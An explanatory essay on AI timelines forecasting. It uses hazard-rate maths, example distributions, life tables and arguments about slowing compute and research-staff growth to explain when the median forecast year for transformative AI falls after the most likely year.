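# Should the median forecast for transformative AI be later than the most likely year?

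## The most likely year, the median year and what is being forecast

Transformative AI means AI with civilisation-wide effects, such as doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so careful forecasters give a probability to each possible year. The public usually hears only one year. It may be the most likely year (the mode) or the year by which arrival is as likely as not (the median), and the two can be several years apart.

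The gap between the most likely year and the median became public in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario set in what was then their most likely year. Some readers still dispute that choice. Their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, gives medians of 2028 for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for a co-author, Eli Lifland.

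### Mode, median and mean

A probability distribution over arrival years assigns a probability p(t) to each year t and a probability to "never", and these add up to 100%. The mode is the year with the highest p(t). The median is the first year in which F(t), the total probability of arrival up to and including year t, is at least 50%.

An invented forecaster might hold the views in the second column here:

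| Year | Probability | Running total | Rescaled without the last row | Running total, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% | 18.5% | 72.3% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% | 15.4% | 87.7% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% | 12.3% | 100% |
| Later or never | 35% | 100% | – | – |

The mode is 2027, provided that no single year after 2031 has a probability above 20%. The cumulative probability is only 47% at the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2030, three years after the mode. Although 2027 is the most likely year, this forecaster thinks arrival in that year is improbable, with a 20% chance.

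If the forecaster becomes certain that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2031, the last row drops out, and dividing the other shares by 0.65 brings them back to 100%. The mode stays at 2027, but the median moves to 2028. It moves only because the forecaster has changed their mind about the years after 2031; the relative likelihood of 2027 and 2028 is the same as before. Most disagreement over medians likewise comes from different views about later years.

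The median comes after the most likely year if the cumulative probability at the end of that year is still below 50%. In the table it is 20%. *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, which implies a similar figure for the team as a whole. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 peaked in 2028 and had its median in 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), which argues for wide distributions, reads that forecast as giving only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak.

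The mean is the average of the years, each weighted by its probability. It hardly features in this debate because "never" is not a year and so cannot be averaged. Even a 0.1% chance of "never" leaves the mean undefined (or infinite, if "never" is treated as infinitely far off). A forecaster can average over only the futures in which the milestone arrives, but the most distant dates then have a large effect on the mean. If, of the 35 leftover points in the table, 5 are for "never" and 30 are at 2060, the mean arrival date is about 2038. If the 30 points are at 2160 instead, the mean rises to about 2070, while the median stays in 2030.

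A forecaster can state a median year without deciding how to divide the probability after that year between later dates and "never". In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do almost everything) would not exist in 2050. Kokotajlo could state a median without deciding how much of that 6% belonged to the 2060s and how much to "never". A forecast has no median year only if it gives "never" more than half of the probability.

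### Skew

Most forecasts of AI arrival are right-skewed, with a longer tail of late dates than of early ones, because a milestone that has not arrived yet cannot arrive before the day of the forecast, while there is no such limit on how late it can arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the 2027 scenario, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2040, which extends two years before the median and twelve years after it. Lifland's median was 2030, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 2033, with a range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's forecast, which is for transformative AI itself, is wider still, with a median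 of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

In a right-skewed distribution, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean, but not always. For example, a forecast might give 25% to 2027, 26% to 2028 and 27% to 2029, and spread the other 22% thinly over the rest of the century. The most likely year is 2029, but the median is 2028, because the cumulative probability passes 50% that year. However long the tail is, the median is later than the mode only if the cumulative probability is still below 50% at the end of the modal year. That depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already.

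### Months, years and presidential terms

A weakness of the mode, which the median does not share, is that it depends on how long the periods are. In the invented forecast, the rest of the present US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, has the 35 points of 2027 and 2028. If 6 of the leftover points belong to 2032, the next term has 12, 10, 8 and 6 points, or 36 in total. The most likely term is then the one that begins in 2029, even though the most likely year is 2027.

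The mode can also shift when the periods are narrower. Suppose the forecaster spreads 2027's 20 points evenly over the year, at about 1.7 a month, but expects one very large training run to finish in March 2028 and puts 4 of 2028's 15 points on that month. March 2028 is then the most likely month, although 2027 is still the most likely year.

The median does not depend on how the calendar is divided, because the cumulative probability by any given date stays the same. Wide periods only make it harder to see when that total crosses 50%. In Kokotajlo's forecast made in early 2026, the most likely year was 2028, which falls in the present presidential term. But by Ord's calculation the next term was more likely than the present one, with 35% of the probability compared with 28%. The median was in 2030 whether the forecast was divided into years or terms.

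The mode is even more fragile when the peak is flat. Moving 3 percentage points from 2027 to 2028 in the table leaves 2027 at 17% and 2028 at 18%, which shifts the mode by a year but doesn't change the median. Real peaks can be about that flat. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the modal one. Lifland and Jurkovic likewise called it "one of the most likely years" in their model-based forecasts. These descriptions don't imply that 2027 was clearly more likely than other years.

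### The milestones

A forecast also has to specify what is arriving. Ord counts transformative AI as having arrived once AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. An older definition, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on the computing power such AI would need, requires an impact at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. Thresholds like these matter for planning, but Ord concedes that people may have trouble naming the year one was crossed, even in hindsight. Forecasters therefore tend to date narrower milestones, and the AI Futures Project uses three that are relevant here.

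The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). As well as coding ability, a SAR needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

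Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, both within AI research and outside it. AI Futures Project says that if such a system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

The gap between forecasts for two milestones can be larger than the gap between the mode and median for one. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by AI Futures Project, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The project's own milestones are closer together. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and Lifland added a year to get a median of 2031 for TED-AI. Comparing the 2027 mode for the coder with the 2031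 median for TED-AI therefore gives a gap of four years, one of which comes from the change of milestone rather than from skew.

Comparing the mode for one milestone with the median for another can also understate the gap between mode and median. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast had its mode in 2028 and its median in December 2030, while the median for AC was late 2029. Comparing the TED-AI mode with the AC median would make the gap look about a year smaller than it is.

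Newspapers made a related mistake when AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025. The Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old modal year with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median value. That output is neither the modal year nor the median year, and the group explained that it can differ significantly from the median of many simulations with varying parameters. The newspapers could have compared Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, which had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from 2027, the old modal year, makes the delay look about a year longer than it was.

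The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as the milestone it predicts. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe and no significant disruption of supply chains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's later forecasts were less clear about their assumptions. The supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition has much the same effect as removing the last row of the table, because the futures it excludes are mostly those in which the milestone arrives late. It can make the median several years earlier without changing the mode, so a conditional median is not comparable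 with an unconditional one either.

The newest forecasts show that the answer can vary with the milestone. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all judged that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A year with more than half of the probability is both the most likely year and the median year, so the two now coincide for SAR. For TED-AI, the same forecasters gave probabilities between 35% and 65% for arrival before 2028. At 35%, 2027 may still be the most likely year, but the median is later.

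Outside the group, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave SAR in 2027 a probability somewhat below 50%. He also said it would be surprising, if nobody slows down, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Together, these suggest a median in 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also listed other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first impact in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Each event would have its own most likely year and median year.

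The dispute is over how much probability belongs after the most likely year. Some argue that growth in computing power and research staff will slow, so the uncertainty "gets smeared out over more years in the right tail", as AI Futures Project put it in reply to a reader. This puts the median later than the most likely year. Others argue that progress will speed up once AI does much of the work of AI research. A milestone that is near would then be reached soon, which would move the median back to the most likely year or even earlier.

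## What the arithmetic of waiting times implies

The median of an ordinary-looking forecast can fall before or after the most likely year, depending mostly on how fast the hazard rate rises, so we can't determine the order from mathematics alone.

### The hazard criterion

When time is continuous rather than counted in whole years, the hazard rate is a function h(t), where t is the number of years from today. If the milestone has not arrived by time t, the chance that it arrives in the next short interval dt is h(t) × dt. Demographers use the same rate for deaths, and *The Penna Model of Biological Aging* notes that it can exceed one, unlike a probability. A constant hazard of 0.1 a year gives a 9.5% chance of arrival within a year, and a constant hazard of 2 a year gives 86%.

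The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard from today until t. The probability S(t) that the milestone still has not arrived at t shrinks at the proportional rate h(t), which means that

S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

The median is the date at which S(t) = 1/2, or equivalently, the cumulative hazard H(t) reaches ln 2, about 0.693. Some forecasts have no median because H(t) never gets that high. For example, if the hazard is 0.1 today and declines as 0.1 × e^(−0.2t), H(t) never exceeds 0.5, so the chance that transformative AI never arrives is 61%.

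The mode takes one more step. For the milestone to arrive at t, it must not have arrived earlier and must then arrive, so the probability density is f(t) = h(t) × S(t). Since S′ = −hS, the slope of the density is

f′ = h′S − h²S = (h′ − h²)S.

S is positive, so the density rises while h′ is greater than h² and falls while it is smaller. If the peak is at some future date m, then h′(m) = h(m)². Missov, Lenart and colleagues (2015), in *The Gompertz force of mortality in terms of the modal age*, derive the same condition for human deaths and rearrange it as h = h′/h, which means that the hazard equals its proportional growth rate at the mode. The growth of the hazard outweighs the shrinking chance that the milestone is still to come until that date, but not afterwards.

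Together, the two results imply that the median is later than the mode exactly when S(m) is above 1/2, which is when H(m) is below 0.693. Forecasts that peak today meet this condition because their H(m) is zero. A rising hazard is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the median to come first.

### Four families of forecast

The examples in this table use four standard shapes of hazard. Times are in years from today.

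| Forecast | Mode | Median | Probability of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.1 | 0 | 6.9 | 0% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.8 | 5.3 | 10 | 21% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 8.5 | 10 | 39% |
| Weibull, k = 5 | 10.3 | 10 | 55% |
| Exponentially rising, a = 0.2, b = 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Exponentially rising, a = 0.05, b = 0.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 58% |

A constant hazard suits someone who thinks a breakthrough could come at any time and sees no trend. Since h′ is zero, the density falls from the start and the mode is the present. Suppose a forecaster gives each year a 10% chance of the breakthrough if it hasn't happened yet. The first year then has a 10% probability, the second 9% and the third 8.1%. The running total passes 50% in the seventh year, which is the median. A falling hazard also puts the mode at the present.

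A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when the wait is the product of many uncertain factors. Let μ be the centre of that curve and σ its standard deviation. The median wait is e^μ. If x = ln t, the logarithm of the density of the wait t is −x − (x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, which peaks at x = μ − σ². The mode is therefore the median multiplied by e^(−σ²). This multiplier is below 1 for any positive σ, so the median is always later than the mode. With σ = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.53, so a median of 10 years goes with a mode of 5.3 years and an 80% range of 3.6 to 28 years. With σ = 0.4 and the same median, the mode would be 8.5 years.

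In a Weibull forecast, the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), where k is the shape parameter. It is constant at k = 1 and rises linearly at k = 2. The cumulative hazard is (t/λ)^k, where λ sets the time scale, so the condition h′ = h² gives H(m) = 1 − 1/k for any k above 1. This is below 0.693, placing the median after the most likely year, only if k is below 1/(1 − ln 2), or about 3.26. Kovchegov, Negrón and colleagues obtain the same threshold in *Extensions of true skewness for unimodal distributions* (2022). At the threshold, the hazard grows nearly fivefold whenever t doubles. The Weibull is somewhat awkward for a milestone that may be near, because for any k above 1 it puts the hazard at zero today.

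The exponentially rising hazard, h(t) = a × e^(bt), which Benjamin Gompertz used to describe human mortality in 1825, avoids that problem. The hazard starts at a and grows at a constant proportional rate b. If a is smaller than b, the rule for the mode puts the peak of the density where the hazard reaches b, at m = (1/b) × ln(b/a). Otherwise the mode is now. The cumulative hazard at the peak is 1 − a/b, so the median is later than the mode whenever a is more than about 31% of b.

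Both examples in the table have a hazard that grows by about 49% a year (b = 0.4), but they start at different levels. With a starting hazard of 0.05, the mode is at 5.2 years and the median is half a year earlier. With a starting hazard of 0.2, the mode is at only 1.7 years, before half of the probability has accumulated, and the median is at 2.2. At this growth rate, the median falls after the mode when the starting hazard is above about 0.12. A forecaster who expects rapid acceleration may therefore have a median later than the mode if arrival is already fairly likely in the coming year.

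In this family, the median can be earlier than the mode by at most about 0.37/b years, which is 11 months when b is 0.4. In a lognormal distribution, the median can be later than the mode by any amount. For example, when σ is 1.5 and the median is 10 years, the mode is about one year.

### Human lifespans

Age at death is a familiar example of a distribution whose median comes before its mode. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies US death rates from 2023 to 100,000 newborns of each sex. Half of the men die by age 80.3, but the most common age at death is 87. For women the median is 84.8 and the mode is 89. The means are lower still, at 75.8 and 81.1, because deaths in youth and middle age pull them down.

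According to the Office for National Statistics, the mean, median and modal ages at death in England and Wales in 2020 were 78.6, 81.8 and 87.1 for men, and 82.6, 85.5 and 89.3 for women. The modal ages exclude deaths before the age of 10.

The American table also illustrates the rule for the mode. A man of 87 has an 11.6% chance of dying within the year, and around that age the chance grows by about 12% a year. The hazard roughly equals its growth rate, so the number of deaths per year of age stops rising. By then 71% of the men have died, whereas a purely exponential hazard can put at most 63% of the probability before the mode. The table exceeds that limit because death rates earlier in life are higher than the growth rate at 87 would imply.

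A forecast of AI can get an early median in the same way. If a forecaster adds a small chance of a surprise breakthrough in each of the next few years, the median moves earlier, while a distant peak hardly moves. But if the early chance is large enough, it becomes the peak. Human lifespans had that shape before the early 1950s, when, the Office for National Statistics reports, deaths in the first year of life outnumbered those at the modal adult age. The most common age at death was zero, and the median was decades later. As infant mortality fell, the most common age at death rose above the median.

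The order of the median and mode also changes as people age. A man who has reached 80 has a median age at death of about 88, while the mode is still 87. Reaching 80 rules out earlier deaths, which moves the median later but leaves the peak where it was. The same thing happens to a forecast whose hazard follows a fixed schedule. In the exponential example with the earlier median, the median starts at 4.7 years. If three years pass without arrival, it moves to 5.5 years from the original date. The mode is still at 5.2 years, so the median is now later, even though the forecaster has learned only that the milestone has not arrived.

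Whether transformative AI resembles human mortality in this respect depends on how likely it is to arrive in the coming year. A newborn is many decades from old age, and the yearly risk of death is tiny for most of that time. If a forecaster already puts the chance of AI arriving in the coming year at 20%, the forecast is more like one for the man of 80 than one for the newborn.

### Why a long tail is not enough

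The textbook order for right-skewed distributions (mode, median, mean) is only a rule of thumb. Von Hippel (2005) collected cases where it fails and found a common pattern, in which one tail is longer but the other contains more of the probability. An artificial example has a triangular density up to the peak, containing 75% of the probability, and an infinitely long exponential tail after it, containing the rest. The usual measure of skewness is positive here because it cubes distances from the mean, which gives distant values great weight. Yet the mean comes before the median, and the median before the mode.

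A tall, narrow spike late in the distribution can also break the order. Von Hippel explains that the spike becomes the mode, but if it is narrow enough it hardly affects the median, mean or skewness. In the invented forecast, the training run expected in March 2028 had a similar effect on the most likely month.

Single-peaked distributions can also break the rule. Abadir (2005), in *The Mean-Median-Mode Inequality*, constructed right-skewed counterexamples, and Orlowski (2025) used computer algebra to find single-peaked densities with each of the six possible orders of mode, median and mean.

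It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since the exceptions among smooth, familiar distributions tend to be small. Weibull distributions with shapes between 3.44 and 3.60 have positive skewness by the usual measure, but their mean, median and mode are in the reverse of the textbook order. At 3.44, however, if the median is ten years, the mode is only about 25 days later. Larger exceptions are easier to produce with data in discrete steps, such as von Hippel's example of the number of adults in American households. In the 2002 survey, 38% of answers were below the median, 49% were equal to it and 13% were above it. The mean was below the median, despite a long tail of large households. Forecasts by calendar year also come in steps, and *The relationship between the mean, median, and mode with grouped data* (2016) warns that the usual order is especially unreliable for grouped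 data.

Some families of distributions always have the textbook order. Besides the lognormal, Kovchegov and colleagues list the exponential (the constant-hazard case) and the gamma. The gamma is relevant to AI because it describes a wait for several breakthroughs in sequence, each with the same constant hazard. If transformative AI requires five more breakthroughs and each takes two years on average, the mode is 8 years away and the median about 9.3. The hazard keeps rising because it becomes more likely over time that only the last breakthrough is missing. But it can never exceed the hazard for that last breakthrough, 0.5 a year, so it levels off and the median stays later than the mode.

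### Uncertain speed and shrinking doublings

Forecasts often have a long late tail partly because the speed of progress is uncertain. Suppose transformative AI is ten units of progress away, and progress may run at 1, 2 or 3 units a year. It then arrives in 10, 5 or 3.3 years. The slow and fast speeds are equally far from the middle one, but the slow speed lengthens the wait by five years, while the fast one shortens it by only 1.7.

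If every speed between 1 and 3 is equally likely, the median wait is 5 years, because half of the speeds are above 2. The probability is densest at the start of the range, so the mode is 3.3 years. The first year of the range, from 3.3 to 4.3 years, has 35% of the probability, while the last, from 9 to 10 years, has 6%. If the speeds instead follow a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median is still 5 years and the mode is 4.5. The mode comes before the median for any symmetrical, single-peaked curve of positive speeds.

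Uncertainty about distance does not have this effect when the speed is known. At 2 units a year, distances of 5, 10 and 15 units take 2.5, 5 and 7.5 years, which are evenly spaced. A forecaster who is uncertain only about distance needs either a skewed distribution over distances or a reason to expect progress to slow down to get a median later than the most likely year.

If progress speeds up on the way, uncertainty about distance has the opposite effect. Let the distance be a number of doublings in some measure of AI capability, and let each doubling take 10% less time than the last, a rule that Lifland and Jurkovic used for part of their 2025 model. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the time for n doublings is

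4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

| Doublings required | Months at a steady 4 months each | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 60 | 32 |
| 25 | 100 | 37 |

On the steady path, the last ten doublings take 40 months. On the accelerating path they take a little over 5, so even if a forecaster has badly underestimated the distance, the delay is short. Possible arrival dates therefore bunch together late in the range. If every distance from 5 to 25 doublings is equally likely, there is a 54% chance of arrival in the last six months of the range and only a 14% chance in the first six. The most likely arrival time is the end of the range, at 37 months, and the median is earlier, at 32 months.

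This depends on the rule holding for as long as the milestone requires. The rule cannot hold forever, because it would produce infinitely many doublings within 40 months. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog called such trends "unphysical" and argued that the abilities of a finite system must stay finite. That objection does not rule out a temporary acceleration. The objection matters most for the longest distances, because the rule must hold for the most doublings there. If the rule breaks down after 15 doublings, the forecasts that require 25 spread out again.

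The bunching also doesn't remove uncertainty about the acceleration itself. With 15 doublings to go and a first doubling of 4 months, arrival takes about 24 months if each doubling is 15% shorter than the last, 32 months if it is 10% shorter, 43 months if it is 5% shorter and 60 months if there is no acceleration. Each five-point drop in the assumed rate of shortening adds more delay than the one before. A forecaster who is sure that progress will accelerate, but unsure how strongly, can therefore still have a forecast with a long late tail. Whether the median falls before or after the mode depends on which uncertainty is larger.

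### When one year has more than half

All of these differences disappear from a calendar-year forecast when one year has more than half of the total probability, including the probability of "never". That year must be the most likely one, and it must also contain the median because the cumulative probability passes 50% during it. The mode and median can still be months apart within the year. For example, a constant hazard of 0.8 a year puts the mode at the start of the forecast and the median about ten months later. The chance of arrival in the first twelve months is 55%, so both fall in the same year of a forecast made in whole years. The mode and median can also fall in the same year when that year has less than half of the probability. If 2027 has 30%, 2028 has 40% and later years have the rest, 2028 is both the most likely year and the median year.

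## The case that slowdowns put the median later

AI has advanced through rapid growth in computing power, money and research staff, none of which can keep growing this fast for long. If that growth slows before transformative AI arrives, each later year brings less progress and a smaller chance of arrival. Much of the probability then falls in the last years of fast growth, and the rest is spread thinly over many later years, which puts the median after the most likely year.

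Lifland used this argument in 2025 to defend the shape of the group's forecast. A critic had run the group's model with very different assumptions about how capable AI already was. The median ranged from 2027 to 2035, but the mode stayed at about 2027 or 2028. Lifland thought it was reasonable for the mode to stay there, because compute and algorithmic progress would probably slow around 2029, when companies could no longer keep increasing investment and research staff at the same rate. The critic blamed the model's assumption of accelerating progress, and Lifland conceded that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting capability was very low. But the argument about inputs does not depend on that model.

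### Slower growth in compute and staff

Benjamin Todd makes this case in detail in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026. The total compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year. Todd expects this growth to continue until at least 2028 and then run into limits.

Some of the recent growth came from sources that will run out. The number of AI chips grew faster than the number of chips overall because AI chips took over factory capacity that had mostly served mobile phones. They now use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's leading AI chips, so their share can at most double. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, grew from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half, so from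 here it can grow only about as fast as the total. Chip designers also made chips about ten times as efficient at AI work by switching to less precise number formats, which was a one-off gain.

Once AI has taken most of the advanced chipmaking capacity, further growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML may be able to support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year from 2029, an estimate that 80,000 Hours takes partly from the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. A ninefold increase, which takes two years at the present rate, would then take about five. Algorithms would still improve, so 80,000 Hours expects two years' worth of progress at the present rate to take three to five years.

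Money and electricity may run short at about the same time. Large technology companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could, in 2028, train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, but another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects more than $10 trillion of capital spending on AI by the end of the decade, and the two discuss whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates and cause a sovereign debt crisis. Current chip sales imply that AI will use at least 4% of the US electricity supply by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40% or more. The US could build the power plants, but construction takes time, and regulation or a shortage of skilled labour might delay it.

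Research staff are the other main input. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so even a constant rate of algorithmic progress requires an exponentially growing workforce, and the supply of talented people is finite. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the workforce to start slowing in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

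A shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experimental compute is a likely driver of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, a chip shortage could weaken that acceleration. 80,000 Hours suggests that two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years if compute and staff both grow much more slowly.

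Suppose a forecaster measures the distance to transformative AI in years of progress at the present pace. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it is less than one such year away, a 15% chance that it is between one and two away, and so on down the second column of the table. The other columns show how the forecast changes if progress slows to a half or a third of its present speed at the start of 2029.

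| Year | Present speed throughout | Half speed from 2029 | One-third speed from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 2031 | 10% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| 2032 | 5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Later or never | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| **Mode** | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
| **Median** | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |

The slowdown delays the median by one or two years but moves the most likely year from 2029 to 2028. At half the present speed, the 20 points that would have accumulated in 2029 take two years to accumulate, so 2028 has the highest single-year probability even though its own probability is unchanged. A forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about growth after 2028 can therefore end up with an earlier most likely year.

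The hazard rate, or the chance of arrival per year, equals the chance per unit of progress multiplied by the units of progress per year. Halving the speed of progress therefore halves the hazard rate, unless each further unit has become more likely to be the last one required. If the forecaster is confident that the milestone is close, the chance per unit may rise quickly enough to outweigh the slower pace, in which case the hazard rate keeps rising after the slowdown begins.

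The AI Futures Project has estimated how much slower growth in inputs would delay its AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The climb from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes a year in the scenario, but at the slower pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This further delay of about a year at most is much smaller than the gap between mode and median in many forecasts, so an input slowdown of this size cannot explain those gaps alone. The group later revised the 65% to about 75%, which would make the dates somewhat earlier.

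Whether the slowdown happens on schedule depends partly on revenue. The leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for over four years. If it reached trillions, the companies could pay for much larger training runs and finance new chip factories. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on plant and equipment over the past five years. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the present price. But 80,000 Hours notes that revenue growth would itself slow if AI stopped gaining new abilities. Lithography machines and power plants also take a long time to build, so even very high revenue in 2028 might not prevent a slowdown of a few years.

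AI may also make up for the slowdown by doing the research itself. 80,000 Hours asks whether AI will be able to fund and carry out its own improvement before the present inputs are exhausted, and expects the answer will probably be clear between 2028 and 2032. If it can, the hazard will not fall as the input argument predicts, and it may rise sharply. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, so abundant AI labour would relieve the shortage of staff more directly than the shortage of compute.

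### This decade or much later

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a short version of this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and described them as "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower probability per year. He argued that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, but that limits on chips, power and the share of GDP spent on training would prevent this from continuing beyond the decade. After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easier improvements, "so the yearly probability of AGI craters".

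These descriptions imply different shapes. The probability per year can fall without any obstacle, since it falls even when the hazard is constant. A lognormal forecast implies a little more, because its hazard peaks and then falls, but the fall can be very gentle. Patel's even-odds date for AI that learns on the job as well as a person was 2032, seven years away at the time. A lognormal with that median and a σ of 0.8 has a hazard that peaks at about 0.14 a year around 2032 and is still about 0.12 in 2040. The yearly chance craters only if the hazard itself drops abruptly, as it might if compute stopped growing.

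How far such a drop delays the median depends on how likely arrival is before the drop. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 a year from the start of 2027 until the end of 2030, and 0.03 from then on. There is a 33% chance of arrival before the drop, and the median is in 2040. If the hazard stayed at 0.1, the median would be at the end of 2033, so the drop delays it by almost seven years. But if the hazard starts at 0.2, there is a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, so the median is in mid-2030 however far the hazard falls afterwards.

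The shortest recent forecasts resemble the second case. Lifland and colleagues now put more than half of the probability for the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, before limits on chips or electricity are likely to have much effect. Patel's view has changed in the same direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. The hazard may still fall after 2030 if AI has not arrived, but these forecasts make that much less important for the median.

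Todd's own forecast in 80,000 Hours still has a substantial tail. Todd very roughly gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades that look fairly normal. Any of these estimates could move by 25 percentage points from day to day, and all of them assume no major pause. If the fast path covers 2027 to 2029 and the probability is spread evenly within each period, each of those three years gets about 13 points and each of the next six gets 5. The median then falls at the end of 2031, after the most likely years.

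The article also claims that the annual chance of reaching AI that can contribute to AI research falls substantially if companies have not built it by 2028–2032. Todd's rough figures for transformative AI support a falling probability per year more than a falling hazard, which is the chance of arrival in a year given that it has not happened yet. If the fast path ends in 2029, the hazard drops from about 16% to 11%. If the fast path runs to the end of 2030, the hazard hardly changes, going from about 12% to 13%. In both versions the median is later than the most likely years, because only 40% of the probability comes before the slowdown.

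Some forecasters go further and hold a distribution with two peaks. On this view, present methods may be only an insight or two short of AGI, in which case it arrives before about 2030. Otherwise it requires several more insights, and the search for them produces a second peak much later. For instance, a forecaster might put 45% on arrival by the end of 2031, with a sharp peak in 2028, and spread the remaining 55% evenly over the following 30 years. The mode is then 2028 and the median is 2034. A real second peak would be rounder, but the arithmetic is similar.

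A median that falls in the low-probability years between the peaks is very sensitive to how the probability is divided between them. If the chance of early arrival rises from 45% to 50%, the median moves from 2034 to 2031. If the chance falls to 40%, the median moves to 2036. The mode is 2028 in all three cases. The forecaster may also consider arrival in the median year quite unlikely. In this example, 2034 has less than 2% of the probability.

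Two-peaked forecasts are hard to justify unless the forecaster has a specific method in mind and good reason to think that if it failed, similar methods would too. Resources take longer to build up than planned, and researchers take time to apply a new insight and find further uses for it. Chips, electricity and staff would also reach their limits at different times. Rapid growth would therefore end gradually, and the hazard should decline over several years. 80,000 Hours also expects progress to slow gradually. A gradual decline still gives a late median if early arrival is less likely than not, but it rarely produces a deep dip followed by a second peak.

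Forecasters can also seem to hold a "soon or much later" view when their forecasts are about different milestones. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These answers fit a forecast with an early peak and a long tail, but they do not establish one, because full automation could come long after AI first surpasses human experts.

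### Obstacles that forecasts leave out

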